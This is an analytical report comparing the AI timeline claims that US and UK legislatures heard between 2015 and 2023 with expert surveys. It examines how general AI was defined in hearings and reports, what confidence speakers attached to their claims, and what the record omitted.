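# AI Timeline Claims Made to Legislatures, 2015 to 2023, Compared with Forecasts and Outcomes

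## What a timeline claim is and how legislatures collect them

An AI timeline claim is a statement about when artificial intelligence will reach a named level of ability. On 26 June 2018, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives heard two such claims within a few minutes. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress and advises it, testified that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". Greg Brockman, co-founder of the AI developer OpenAI, then testified that "we can't confidently rule it out", given how fast the field was moving.

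A member of Congress would have struggled to judge between the two witnesses. Neither gave a year or a probability, and they meant slightly different things by general AI. Persons was summarising a study that drew on a meeting of experts from the year before, while Brockman spoke for an organisation that was trying to build the technology. Members of other legislatures faced much the same difficulty between 2015 and 2023, when witnesses, officials and advisers told them how far off human-level AI was.

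### The kinds of record

Most testimony to a House committee exists in two versions. Witnesses generally file a written statement in advance, often 24 to 48 hours ahead, and then summarise it aloud before members question them for five minutes each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). The two versions can differ in important ways. Aloud, Persons asserted that general AI was unlikely for decades. The written statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (Persons, 2018), attributed that view to "some observers" and left out the spoken phrase "if at all". Persons therefore made a forecast aloud but only reported other people's in writing. The written wording is probably the better guide to what the GAO would have defended, though the members in the room heard the spoken wording.

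House rules require any transcript to be verbatim or close to it, and allow only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections. Errors can remain, and the official transcript of the 2018 hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), has Brockman saying "combinational power" where he plainly meant computational power. A more serious problem is that the plain-text edition replaces the prepared statements with notices that the graphics are not available. Anyone who searches only that text will find Persons's assertion but miss the hedge in his prepared statement.

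Only some evidence is given under oath. The chair of a House committee may swear witnesses in, but most committees rarely do so outside investigations, and the 2018 transcript records no oath. The oath matters less for forecasts than one might expect, because a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is neither perjury nor a criminal false statement. Perjury consists of swearing to something material that one does not believe. A separate federal offence covers false statements in congressional investigations and reviews, even unsworn ones, but *False Statements and Perjury* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that prosecutors must show the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive.

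British law works similarly. Committees at Westminster can take evidence on oath, and lying under oath is both perjury and a contempt of Parliament. However, *Evidence under oath, perjury and parliamentary privilege* (Horne, 2015) found no record of any witness punished for perjury since the Perjury Act of 1911. UK Parliament's guidance for witnesses, *Give evidence to a select committee*, asks that written evidence be honest, accurate and a true representation of the witness's views. An oath therefore gives some assurance that a witness believed the date they gave, but not that they had good grounds for it.

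The disclosure rules also don't help members much in judging a witness's motives. A non-governmental witness before a House committee must list recent federal grants and contracts so that members can take them into account, but this requirement does not cover what the founder of an AI company stood to gain if Congress came to believe that general AI was near.

After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee may print the answers. Witnesses have time to check these answers, which can reveal more than the oral testimony. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the 2018 hearing, asked each witness about the research path to general AI. Persons replied that the GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI", in the answers printed with the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence*.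 (Narrow AI means systems built for particular tasks, such as recognising faces or preparing tax returns; AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Persons had made the most definite timeline claim of any witness that morning, but it rested on a study that was not designed to examine the question, and members could not have known this from the oral testimony alone.

Several House committees require staff to write members a short briefing paper on the subject before a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). For the June 2018 hearing, the majority staff of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology wrote a one-page *Hearing Charter* (2018). It listed the difference between narrow and general intelligence among the matters to be understood, but gave no dates. Such papers are useful mainly as evidence of what information members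 were given.

Members also make timeline claims themselves, which are good evidence of what legislators believed but weak evidence of what experts thought. Comstock said in her opening statement, before any witness had spoken, that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". Committee staff usually have the written statements by then, so her remark may have echoed the GAO's written statement. If so, counting the two as separate opinions would overstate how widely the view was shared.

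The last kind of record is the report that a legislature's advisers write for it. Persons's testimony summarised one, which the GAO published in March 2018. The report drew on a two-day forum of 21 participants in July 2017, a literature review and interviews with further specialists. This process is much more thorough than one person's testimony can be, but it takes time. Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois and a former particle physicist, complained at the hearing that expert opinions gathered a year earlier were already a little dated. The summary also loses detail. A reader cannot tell from "some observers believe" who the observers were, how many disagreed with them, or what odds any of them would have given.

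### Which event, exactly?

Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but speakers differ on the details. The 2018 hearing included at least three definitions. Comstock described it as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks". Persons described it as intelligence equal to or beyond that of humans. Brockman gave OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

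Comstock and Brockman described different events. A system could meet Comstock's description by behaving intelligently across a range of tasks, even if it did every one of them worse than a competent person. Brockman's description requires much more. The system must outperform people and work largely on its own, and the work includes starting companies and writing books. Under questioning, Brockman added cleaning up disaster sites, which requires a machine that can act in the physical world. But because Brockman said "most", a system could qualify while people remained better at many jobs. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the third witness, later wrote to the committee that researchers had little consensus on whether the distinction between AGI and AI made sense.

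Researchers who survey AI experts have tried to define their terms more strictly. They use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to mean machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" to mean the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both terms describe what is technically possible, whether or not any employer uses the machines.

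In the 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, 69 years later, even though the two sound almost interchangeable. If anything, HLMI should come second, since an occupation is made up of tasks. A date is nearly useless without its definition, because an adviser could have cited this one survey to tell a legislature either that experts expected human-level AI before mid-century or that they expected it in the next century.

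### Probability, confidence and direction

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive can say more by giving the probability that it will have arrived by each date than by naming a single year. Suppose that in 2018 someone put the chance of AGI at 5% by 2023, 20% by 2038, 50% by 2060 and 80% by 2100, leaving 20% for later or never. (The numbers are invented.) The median forecast is then 2060, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2060, and it does not show the 20% chance of arrival within twenty years. A legislator deciding whether to prepare early might care more about that chance than about the median.

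Both statements from the hearing could fairly describe this forecaster's views. "Unlikely for decades, if at all" fits the 20% chance by 2038 and the 20% chance that it comes after 2100 or never, and "We can't confidently rule it out" fits the 5% chance in the next five years. Persons and Brockman differed in emphasis, and Brockman said outright that AGI might come sooner than people commonly expected. But their statements are compatible with a single set of beliefs, and without numbers, members could not tell how much the two disagreed.

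Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts. The first arrival of AGI, on any one definition, can happen only once, so nobody can establish from that event alone whether a given witness was calibrated. Researchers can instead pool many claims or check smaller predictions that have already come due.

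A single forecast can still be scored. A common method, the Brier score, takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, with lower scores being better. It penalizes misplaced certainty equally in both directions. A witness who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores 1, the worst possible score, and so does a witness who gives 100% to an event that does not happen. A witness who says 50% scores 0.25 in either case.

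A timeline claim can be wrong in its direction or in its confidence. Direction is whether the predicted date was too early or too late. Confidence is how certain the speaker was, and it should be judged against the evidence available at the time. Arguments about AI timelines often confuse the two by treating long timelines as cautious and short ones as reckless, or the reverse. In 2018, "certainly not for decades" and "certainly within five years" could both have been overconfident, because the evidence did not support certainty either way. The outcome alone does not show whether a speaker was overconfident, because an overconfident prediction can turn out to be right and an unlikely event can follow a sensible forecast. A witness can also misinform the committee by being underconfident, for example by insisting that nobody can say anything about timing when the evidence has narrowed the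 range.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman came close to drawing this distinction when he told the committee that it "seems unwise to be too confident in either direction". Comstock's "we are decades away" has no hedge. Persons's spoken version includes "unlikely", and the written version also attributes the claim to others. All of them suggest a late date, but they would not deserve the same score for confidence.

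### Which statements count

To be compared with the forecasts of its day, a statement must be in a legislature's public record, have a date, and refer to timing. The date matters because "decades away" meant something different in 2023 than in 2016. The timing requirement is deliberately loose, so a named year, a vague horizon, or a refusal to rule out an early arrival all satisfy it. Members' remarks and advisers' reports qualify as well as testimony, provided the three are kept distinct.

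Statements gathered in this way are not a fair sample of expert opinion, chiefly because committees choose their witnesses. Staff often interview candidates first. A committee may try to have every reasonable view represented or invite only people with a particular view, as the Congressional Research Service explained in its companion guide to arranging witnesses (2015). The minority party in the House has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but the chair still controls how they appear, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If several witnesses in a row say "decades", their agreement might reflect the state of the field or just which experts the staff knew.

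Most witnesses say nothing about timing. Li gave no date for general AI in her 2018 testimony, which was about education, diversity and the effects of systems already in use. Such silence is hard to interpret, because some witnesses may have thought human-level AI too remote to mention, others may have thought the question unanswerable, and many had come to talk about something else. Those who volunteer a date may hold stronger views than their colleagues. In Britain, witnesses can also ask a committee to treat their evidence as confidential, so some claims may never become public.

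The record is also thin for 2015, the start of the period. Senator Ted Cruz chaired a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" in November 2016, with Brockman among the five witnesses. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Cruz's office, described it as the first hearing Congress had devoted solely to the subject. Any timeline claim made to Congress in 2015 would therefore have come up in a hearing about something else.

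## What the US Congress was told before 2023

On 12 October 2016, seven weeks before Senator Cruz's hearing, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which put general AI decades away. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, wrote the report for the administration and the public rather than for Congress. But the Senate Commerce Committee drew attention to it when announcing the hearing, in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), and Greg Brockman of OpenAI cited it in his testimony. For senators new to the subject, it was probably the closest thing to an official view of when general AI would arrive.

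### The White House report

In the report's cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans" within 20 years, a period that ends in October 2036. In the main text, the council's technology committee endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, "that General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". The committee's forecast has a less specific date but is worded more categorically, with "will not" in place of "very unlikely".

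The council defined general AI as a future system whose behaviour appears at least as intelligent as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks". A machine that did most intellectual work better than people, but was poor at a few kinds of it, would not meet this definition. Such a demanding definition makes a late date easier to defend, so anyone who repeated "at least decades" without the definition was making a bolder claim than the council had.

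The evidence for a consensus was thin. The White House had helped run five public workshops that year and received 161 responses to a public request for information, but neither the sentence about the consensus nor its footnote mentions them. According to the footnote, expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The earliest date was only 14 years off, well within the period in which Holdren and Smith thought general AI very unlikely.

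Later in the report, the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Four in five respondents expected human-level AI eventually, and half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. That was 24 years away, which just about counts as "decades" but is hard to reconcile with the cover letter. If "very unlikely" means a 10% chance by 2036, a respondent who gave 50% by 2040 could agree with the letter only by putting 10 percentage points on the first 20 years and 40 on the next four, and few people would spread their expectations like that. The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and was entitled to prefer its own judgement, but the only numerical forecast it cited gave a considerably higher chance of an early arrival than its headline claim did.

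The report based its case for a late date mostly on history. Researchers had tried for decades to widen narrow systems into general ones and had made little progress. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The report also contains evidence for an earlier date. On a well-known image recognition test, where people make errors about 5% of the time, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, a pace of improvement that surprised experts.

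Another footnote cites a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than chance. Simon's mistake is a fair reason to doubt anyone who promises general AI in a decade, but the review also gives reason to doubt any confident 20-year forecast, including the one in the cover letter.

The council's policy advice depended little on the date. It argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears about superintelligent AI were justified. The government should address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. The council also recommended that the government watch for milestones on the way to general AI, and researchers suggested several. One was a robot that could do the full range of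 routine housecleaning as well as a person. Another was progress in transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to master another quickly. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might soon learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Such milestones were more useful to a legislator than a forecast of "decades", because they gave some warning if the forecast was going wrong.

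### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Cruz jokingly asked the panel "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films (Route Fifty, 2016). Eric Horvitz, then director of Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and interim co-chair of the non-profit Partnership on AI, began his answer by saying that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood.

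That was a reasonable reply, but the question combined two issues: when machines will match people and whether they will turn against them. A witness could dismiss the film plot without giving a view on when human-level AI might arrive.

Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the senators a short history of the field. Its founders had proposed in 1955 that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer, but progress was slower than they hoped. Over the previous decade, the development and use of AI applications had accelerated because of more data, cheaper storage, greater computing power and better methods. Horvitz also thought that famous victories, such as the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion, gave a false impression that AI advanced in large jumps, when it had advanced through a steady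 stream of smaller innovations. The history includes no date for general AI. A senator could have taken it as a reason to expect continued acceleration, or as a reminder that experts had been too hopeful before.

Brockman's written evidence also mixed caution and expectation. He warned in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that "advanced AI has seemed just around the corner for decades" and that it was very easy to sensationalise the research. But he also wrote, "We're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones."

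Brockman used "general" in a fairly modest sense in 2016. He meant systems that would have a range of abilities, solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. They would not have to match people, so general AI in his sense could arrive long before general AI in the White House's sense. A reader of both documents who missed this difference would have greatly overestimated how far apart their timelines were.

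Brockman gave no date. He wanted the government to monitor the field, forecast its progress and predict when significant applications would appear. He cited self-driving car contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to show that public tests reveal real progress and encourage more of it. In 2004 the best car managed seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams completed a complex urban course. The contests also show that a poor result on a new task may be a weak guide to the next few years.

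Most of the discussion seems to have been about topics other than AI timelines. The Register (2016) reported that senators pressed the witnesses on how to keep the United States ahead of its competitors. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016) noted members' interest in removing barriers to innovation. Andrew Moore (2016), dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google vice president, talked about the shortage of skilled people and suggested emphasizing science and mathematics from elementary school, according to Route Fifty.

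### The House hearings of 2018

In early 2018, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a series of hearings on AI called "Game Changers". Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI and had surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence, testified in February. Jack Clark, Brockman's colleague at OpenAI, testified in April and also argued for measuring and forecasting AI progress. This was advice on how Congress could learn when to expect new capabilities, not a prediction of when AGI would come.

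The House Science hearing of 26 June 2018 dealt with timing much more directly. Barbara Comstock, the Virginia Republican who chaired it, said in her opening remarks that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". She had just defined AGI as intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, but the sentence immediately before this claim was about "robots or machines with human intelligence". "Such" most naturally refers to those machines, so she probably meant human-level AI rather than AGI under the looser definition. She cited no forecast. She then turned to her constituents' short-term concerns, which she said included privacy, cybersecurity and jobs.

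Tim Persons of the GAO, the first witness to speak, said general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". He gave no forecast or survey to support this claim, and moved on to narrow systems that already outperformed people at particular tasks. He did not say what he meant by "fully", and a machine might achieve much of general AI well before all of it.

### Brockman's argument from computing power

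Brockman told the same members that AGI might be in reach "sooner than commonly expected". He began by saying that AI systems depend on data, computing power and algorithms. He said data was becoming less of an obstacle because newer systems needed fewer human-labelled examples. One of OpenAI's recent models had learned from 7,000 books, and a simulated robot could produce as much training data as the available computers allowed.

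OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Brockman took Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer hardware, to be a doubling every 18 months, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase over the same period.

These figures are consistent with each other. An increase of 300,000 times takes a little over 18 doublings, and at three and a half months each that is about five years and four months. In the same time Moore's law allows roughly three and a half doublings, which is about 12 times. (Brockman's written statement rounded the period up to six years. A full six years at that rate would have produced an increase of more than a million times.)

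Brockman expected the trend to continue for at least five more years, even without a hardware breakthrough. He asked members to imagine a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, and then, five years later, 100 million years, a further increase of about 125,000 times. This was the most precise forecast anyone made at the hearing, and its five years ended in 2023.

The difficult step in the argument is getting from computing power to intelligence. More computing had helped neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind most of the recent progress, to recognise images, translate languages and play complicated games. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced a system that played the team strategy game Dota at a semi-professional level. But these successes do not show that still more computing would produce AGI, which OpenAI defined as a machine able to outperform people at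 most economically valuable work. AGI might have required an idea that nobody had yet had.

Brockman acknowledged this, calling it an open question whether the growth in computing, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough. He concluded only that "we can't confidently rule it out". His evidence supported that conclusion, but it was not good enough for him to tell members whether the chance that more computing would lead to AGI was 2% or 40%, a number they could have used.

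### Lipinski's question

Dan Lipinski of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the research subcommittee, told Brockman that he seemed to disagree with the GAO report about how quickly AGI could come. Lipinski asked him, "Is there something you think that GAO is missing?", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's transcript.

Brockman replied that he did not know the report well enough to comment, although his written statement mentioned that OpenAI had taken part in a GAO-led study of AI the year before. He said that arguments about AGI tended to rest on emotion or intuition, and returned to the growth in computing. He said this growth meant that for the next five years, while the hardware trend lasted, "we're in a fog" and confident projections would be hard to make, but it did not mean that AGI would happen soon.

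Persons referred respectfully to "our Silicon Valley innovators who are upstarts" and agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were all advancing together. But he said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical about the rate at which general AI may come". He said the problems were extremely complex, and human intelligence was especially hard to imitate when nobody had properly defined or understood it. He also said the GAO's experts had talked about AI helping people rather than replacing them. Lipinski, short of time, then interrupted him to ask about jobs.

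Persons's answer was much weaker than his opening statement. Someone can be mildly sceptical about the speed of progress without thinking that general AI is unlikely for decades, let alone doubting that it will ever come. Such a person could also accept everything Brockman had said.

Persons's reasons for doubting a rapid arrival were also less decisive than they sound. If nobody understands intelligence well, building it may be difficult, but predicting how long that will take is difficult too, so he should have been less sure that it would take a long time.

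Bill Foster, the former physicist who complained that the GAO's expert opinions were a year old, largely agreed with Brockman. He had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s and had recently worked through part of a tutorial on modern ones during a government shutdown. He said the algorithms were not very different, but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas. He gave no date for this, but he was the only member to engage with the technical argument. He used that argument to press for the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on technology until Congress stopped funding it in the 1990s.

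### What the GAO's claim rested on

Persons told the subcommittees that the first of three insights from the GAO's recent work was the distinction between narrow and general AI. But the GAO's assessment "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI", according to the written answer to Comstock.

The two statements can both be true, because a study can explain how two kinds of AI differ without investigating when anyone will build the more advanced kind. The GAO added that its assessment described various definitions of AI and offered a way to think about how narrow AI and AGI develop. This was a three-wave scheme from John Launchbury of DARPA. The first wave is software that follows rules written by experts, such as a program for preparing taxes. The second is machine learning, which includes voice assistants and self-driving cars. Third-wave systems would also understand context and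 explain their reasoning, and Launchbury thought the field was just entering this stage. The scheme puts developments in order but does not include estimates of how long each will take.

The GAO's written statement also suggests that the forecast did not come from the forum of experts. In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's printed record, the GAO credits many points to "forum participants" or "one participant", including views on jobs, data sharing and liability for crashes. It credits the sentence about general AI being decades away, which appears earlier among the definitions, only to "some observers". Nothing in the statement shows that the 21 participants discussed when general AI would arrive or agreed on it.

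The GAO's admission should not be given too much weight. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses in writing about psychopathic AI, machine compassion and algorithms that override their data, and Persons repeatedly began his answers by saying that the assessment had not addressed the issue. Auditors are trained to stay within the work they have done. But that habit makes the spoken claim more notable, because the GAO would probably not have put "unlikely for decades if at all" in writing as its own finding.

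Persons's claim is therefore decent evidence that many informed people in 2018 thought general AI was a long way off. It is weak evidence that they were right, and even weaker evidence that general AI might never arrive, as the spoken "if at all" suggested. The claim deserved less trust from members of Congress than the GAO's audits usually do.

### Two witnesses who gave no date

In her written answers, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was also chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, questioned whether Congress should focus on AGI, writing, "I caution against the notion of 'AGI' as the focus of this endeavor". One reason was that researchers did not agree that the concept was useful, but she gave more weight to the effects existing AI was already having on finance, criminal justice and health care. That is a good argument for attending to existing systems, but it does not help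 a legislator decide whether to prepare for more powerful ones as well.

Li made one remark that bears on timing, telling Foster that AI might still be in its "pre-Newtonian days", meaning that it had not yet found its basic laws. This would suggest a long wait if engineers had to understand intelligence before they could build it. But Brockman, answering a written question from Comstock, noted that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, relied more on experimental results than on theory. If he was right, machines could improve rapidly while the science remained immature.

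Jaime Carbonell directed the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and had worked on AI for more than 40 years. He missed the hearing because of a medical emergency, but his written testimony gives the clearest explanation in the record of the difference between narrow and general AI. In his example, a person who can drive a car can usually drive a small truck after a few awkward moments. Software trained to drive a car might cause a disaster in the truck, because the cameras would be higher and the stopping distance longer, and engineers would have to retrain it from scratch.

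Carbonell was working on this problem of transfer, which the White House report had listed as a possible milestone, and called it "a small but important step towards AGI". He regarded AGI as an aspirational goal and did not estimate how many more steps remained. Three members sent him written questions after the hearing, but none asked how far off AGI was.

### The claims side by side

| Date | Speaker and role | Words about timing | Meaning of general AI | Forecast cited |
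|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2016 | John Holdren and Megan Smith, White House officials | "very unlikely", within 20 years | Broad intelligence equal to or beyond that of humans | None in the letter |
| 12 October 2016 | Technology committee, National Science and Technology Council | "will not be achieved for at least decades" | At least as advanced as a person across all cognitive tasks | Müller and Bostrom's survey, later in the report |
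| 30 November 2016 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones" | Many abilities, with some improvisation | None |
| 26 June 2018 | Barbara Comstock, subcommittee chair | "we are decades away" | Machines with human intelligence | None |
| 26 June 2018 | Tim Persons, GAO, aloud | "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all" | Equal to or beyond human intelligence | None |
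| 26 June 2018 | Tim Persons, GAO, in writing | "unlikely to be achieved for decades" | Comparable to a human, or beyond, across human contexts | None; credited to "some observers" |
| 26 June 2018 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | "we can't confidently rule it out" | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's study of computing power; none for AGI |

Nobody in the table gave a numerical probability of their own, and only Holdren and Smith set a time limit. The agreement on "decades" may not reflect three independent opinions. The White House committee endorsed a consensus among unnamed experts, the GAO reported the view of unnamed observers, and Comstock may have been repeating the GAO. All three statements could rest on the views of some of the same people.

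### The 2021 commission

In 2018, Congress also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This date does not belong among the timeline claims in the table because it was a deadline for the government to adopt AI, not a prediction of how capable AI would be.

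## What parliaments outside the United States were told

On 24 May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, told members of the House of Commons that the average AI expert saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Tim Persons's statement to Congress that general AI was unlikely for decades came two years later.

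Cotton-Barratt was reporting other people's opinions, as Persons later did in writing, but he said whose they were and roughly how they varied. An MP could therefore have used them to decide how much preparation was worthwhile. Other experts had told the committee something quite different earlier in the same sitting.

### The Commons hearing of May 2016

Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the committee, opened by contrasting Elon Musk's warning that AI developers were "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was "still decades away". Like Barbara Comstock in Washington, she used the word "decades" before any witness did.

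Nick Jennings, who represented a Royal Society working group on machine learning and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser, replied that general AI of the kind seen in films was "an extremely long way away" because building it was an exceedingly difficult scientific and engineering challenge. He gave no year and cited no survey.

Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, then asked about *The Terminator*, six months before Senator Cruz did. Stringer wanted to know whether there was any danger, "even in the middle distance", of AI getting out of control. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, asked what "middle distance" meant, then said that "we are an awfully long way away from 'Terminator'". Stephen Muggleton, who represented the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said "Absolutely", and Buckingham added, "We all agree."

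Jennings made the strongest claim, saying that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". Taken literally, this forecast extends to 2076 if the youngest person in the room was 25 and could expect to live to 85. But Stringer's question, like Cruz's, combined two issues, so it is unclear whether Jennings was ruling out human-level AI or only a machine revolt. His reason, that "we just do not know how to do it", has the same weakness as the one Persons gave in 2018.

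The panel agreed less strongly than Buckingham suggested. When Stringer asked whether it might happen in the more distant future, Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, said only that the future was "notoriously difficult to predict".

Blackwood asked the second panel how close "intelligent general purpose machines" were. Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident about this, then gave the survey figures. He was referring to AI reaching human level "in almost all domains". He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought their judgement should be taken seriously because they know the technology better than outsiders.

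Cotton-Barratt's estimate of an even chance by 2040 to 2050 is hard to reconcile with Jennings's answers. An MP who was 40 at the hearing would be 64 in 2040 and 74 in 2050. Jennings's panel had already finished when Cotton-Barratt gave his figures, and nobody asked him why they differed so much from what the committee had just heard.

Blackwood picked up one of the figures. She told Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, that the potential for general AI in the 2020s "is 10%". She left out the experts, the words "may be" and the later dates. Moyes replied that he had "no idea" about the future of general intelligence, which was not his field. Blackwood had therefore put the day's only numerical forecast to a witness who could not assess it, and the discussion moved on to weapons.

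Cotton-Barratt's advice did not depend much on when general AI would arrive. He argued that it deserved attention even if it was "some decades off", because it could transform society. He thought that for most technologies it would be too early to study how to control systems that did not yet exist, but that the possible effects of general AI were large enough to justify starting early. He told the MPs to check that any rules they wrote for existing systems would still work after "possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities", rather than try to settle the long-term questions themselves.

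At the end, Blackwood said that both panels had given the same clear message, that many of these technologies were at an early stage and nobody knew where the revolution was going. Both panels would probably have accepted this summary, but it left out how much the witnesses disagreed. One expected no trouble in anyone's lifetime, and another reported a 10% chance of human-level AI within 14 years.

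### What the 2016 report kept

Huw Price had also told the committee in writing in April 2016, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that most AI researchers in a recent survey thought general AI would more likely than not arrive "well within this century". Price, a Cambridge philosopher and co-founder of the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was citing Müller and Bostrom's survey, which also appears in the White House report. He defined general AI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a person can, and cautioned that its arrival was hard to predict because it might depend on an unknown number of new ideas.

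Price also wrote that general AI might be "only" decades away, and took this as a reason to start work. An AI researcher had recently used the words "decades away" to dispel the popular impression that general AI was just around the corner. Both men could have had the same date in mind. Thirty years is a long time to a minister planning a budget, but not to someone who thinks the preparations will take a generation, so "decades away" could support either doing nothing or starting at once.

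The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day as the White House report. Its introduction mentions a "continuing debate" about when general AI might be achieved and whether it is even possible. This is accurate but doesn't show how opinion was divided. The preceding sentence cites a numbered paragraph of Price's evidence for the point that nobody had yet developed general AI, and the survey is in the next paragraph of that evidence. Whoever drafted the introduction probably saw the survey and decided that it was not needed.

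In its chapter on ethics and law, the committee wrote that "some of the more transformational impacts of AI might still be decades away". This claim covers only some impacts, is qualified by "might", and does not mention general AI. In the same paragraph, the committee cited Cotton-Barratt in support of the view that ethical and legal questions deserved attention now, but neither this passage nor the introduction mentions his 10% chance or his dates from 2040 to 2050. Both passages also omit Jennings's remark about lifetimes. Softening the claims at both extremes made the committee's report harder to fault but less informative.

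The omitted figures were relevant to the committee's recommendation of a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to examine the implications of "recent and potential developments". Price and several other contributors had also asked for a standing body. Price wanted it to focus explicitly on the long term because he feared that short-term concerns would otherwise always push long-term ones aside. The committee's proposal allowed for long-term work but did not protect it. A 10% chance of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s would have been the strongest argument for the protection Price wanted, but readers of those passages did not learn that experts had given such odds.

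The public statement accompanying the report was even vaguer. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said that AI "has some way to go" before it resembled the systems and robots of *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016). She added that science fiction was slowly becoming science fact.

### From Wooldridge's evidence to the government's reply

The House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017. It received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses. Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, was one of the first. In an account published by the University of Oxford, he recalled that the committee called him because of his written evidence. He appeared on 10 October 2017 alongside Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who was leading a review of AI for the government,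 and Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the survey that Price had cited.

Wooldridge explained the difference between narrow and general AI and stressed that there had not been much actual progress in general AI, according to FinanceFeeds' *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*. The following April, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) stated as fact that there had been "little to no progress" in developing artificial general intelligence, citing Wooldridge's written evidence in a footnote. This wording is a little stronger than the press account of his spoken remarks, though it may follow his written evidence.

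Wooldridge's claim was about the past, but most readers would have taken it as a reason to expect a long wait. It also helped set the scope of the rest of the peers' report. In the same paragraph, they said that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI unless they stated otherwise, because narrow systems had made so much progress and were likely to affect people's lives the most.

Whether the claim was right depends on what counts as progress. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence defined general AI as a machine that could think, or convincingly simulate, "all of the intellectual capacities of a human being". Few partial achievements look impressive by that standard. Yet the peers wrote that deep learning had allowed machines to replicate human abilities that had resisted conventional computing, such as recognising objects and faces. This was progress towards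 general AI if the same methods would eventually produce it, given more data and computing power, but not if it needed something different. The peers did not discuss that question alongside the claim, though Greg Brockman put the case for computing power to Congress two months later.

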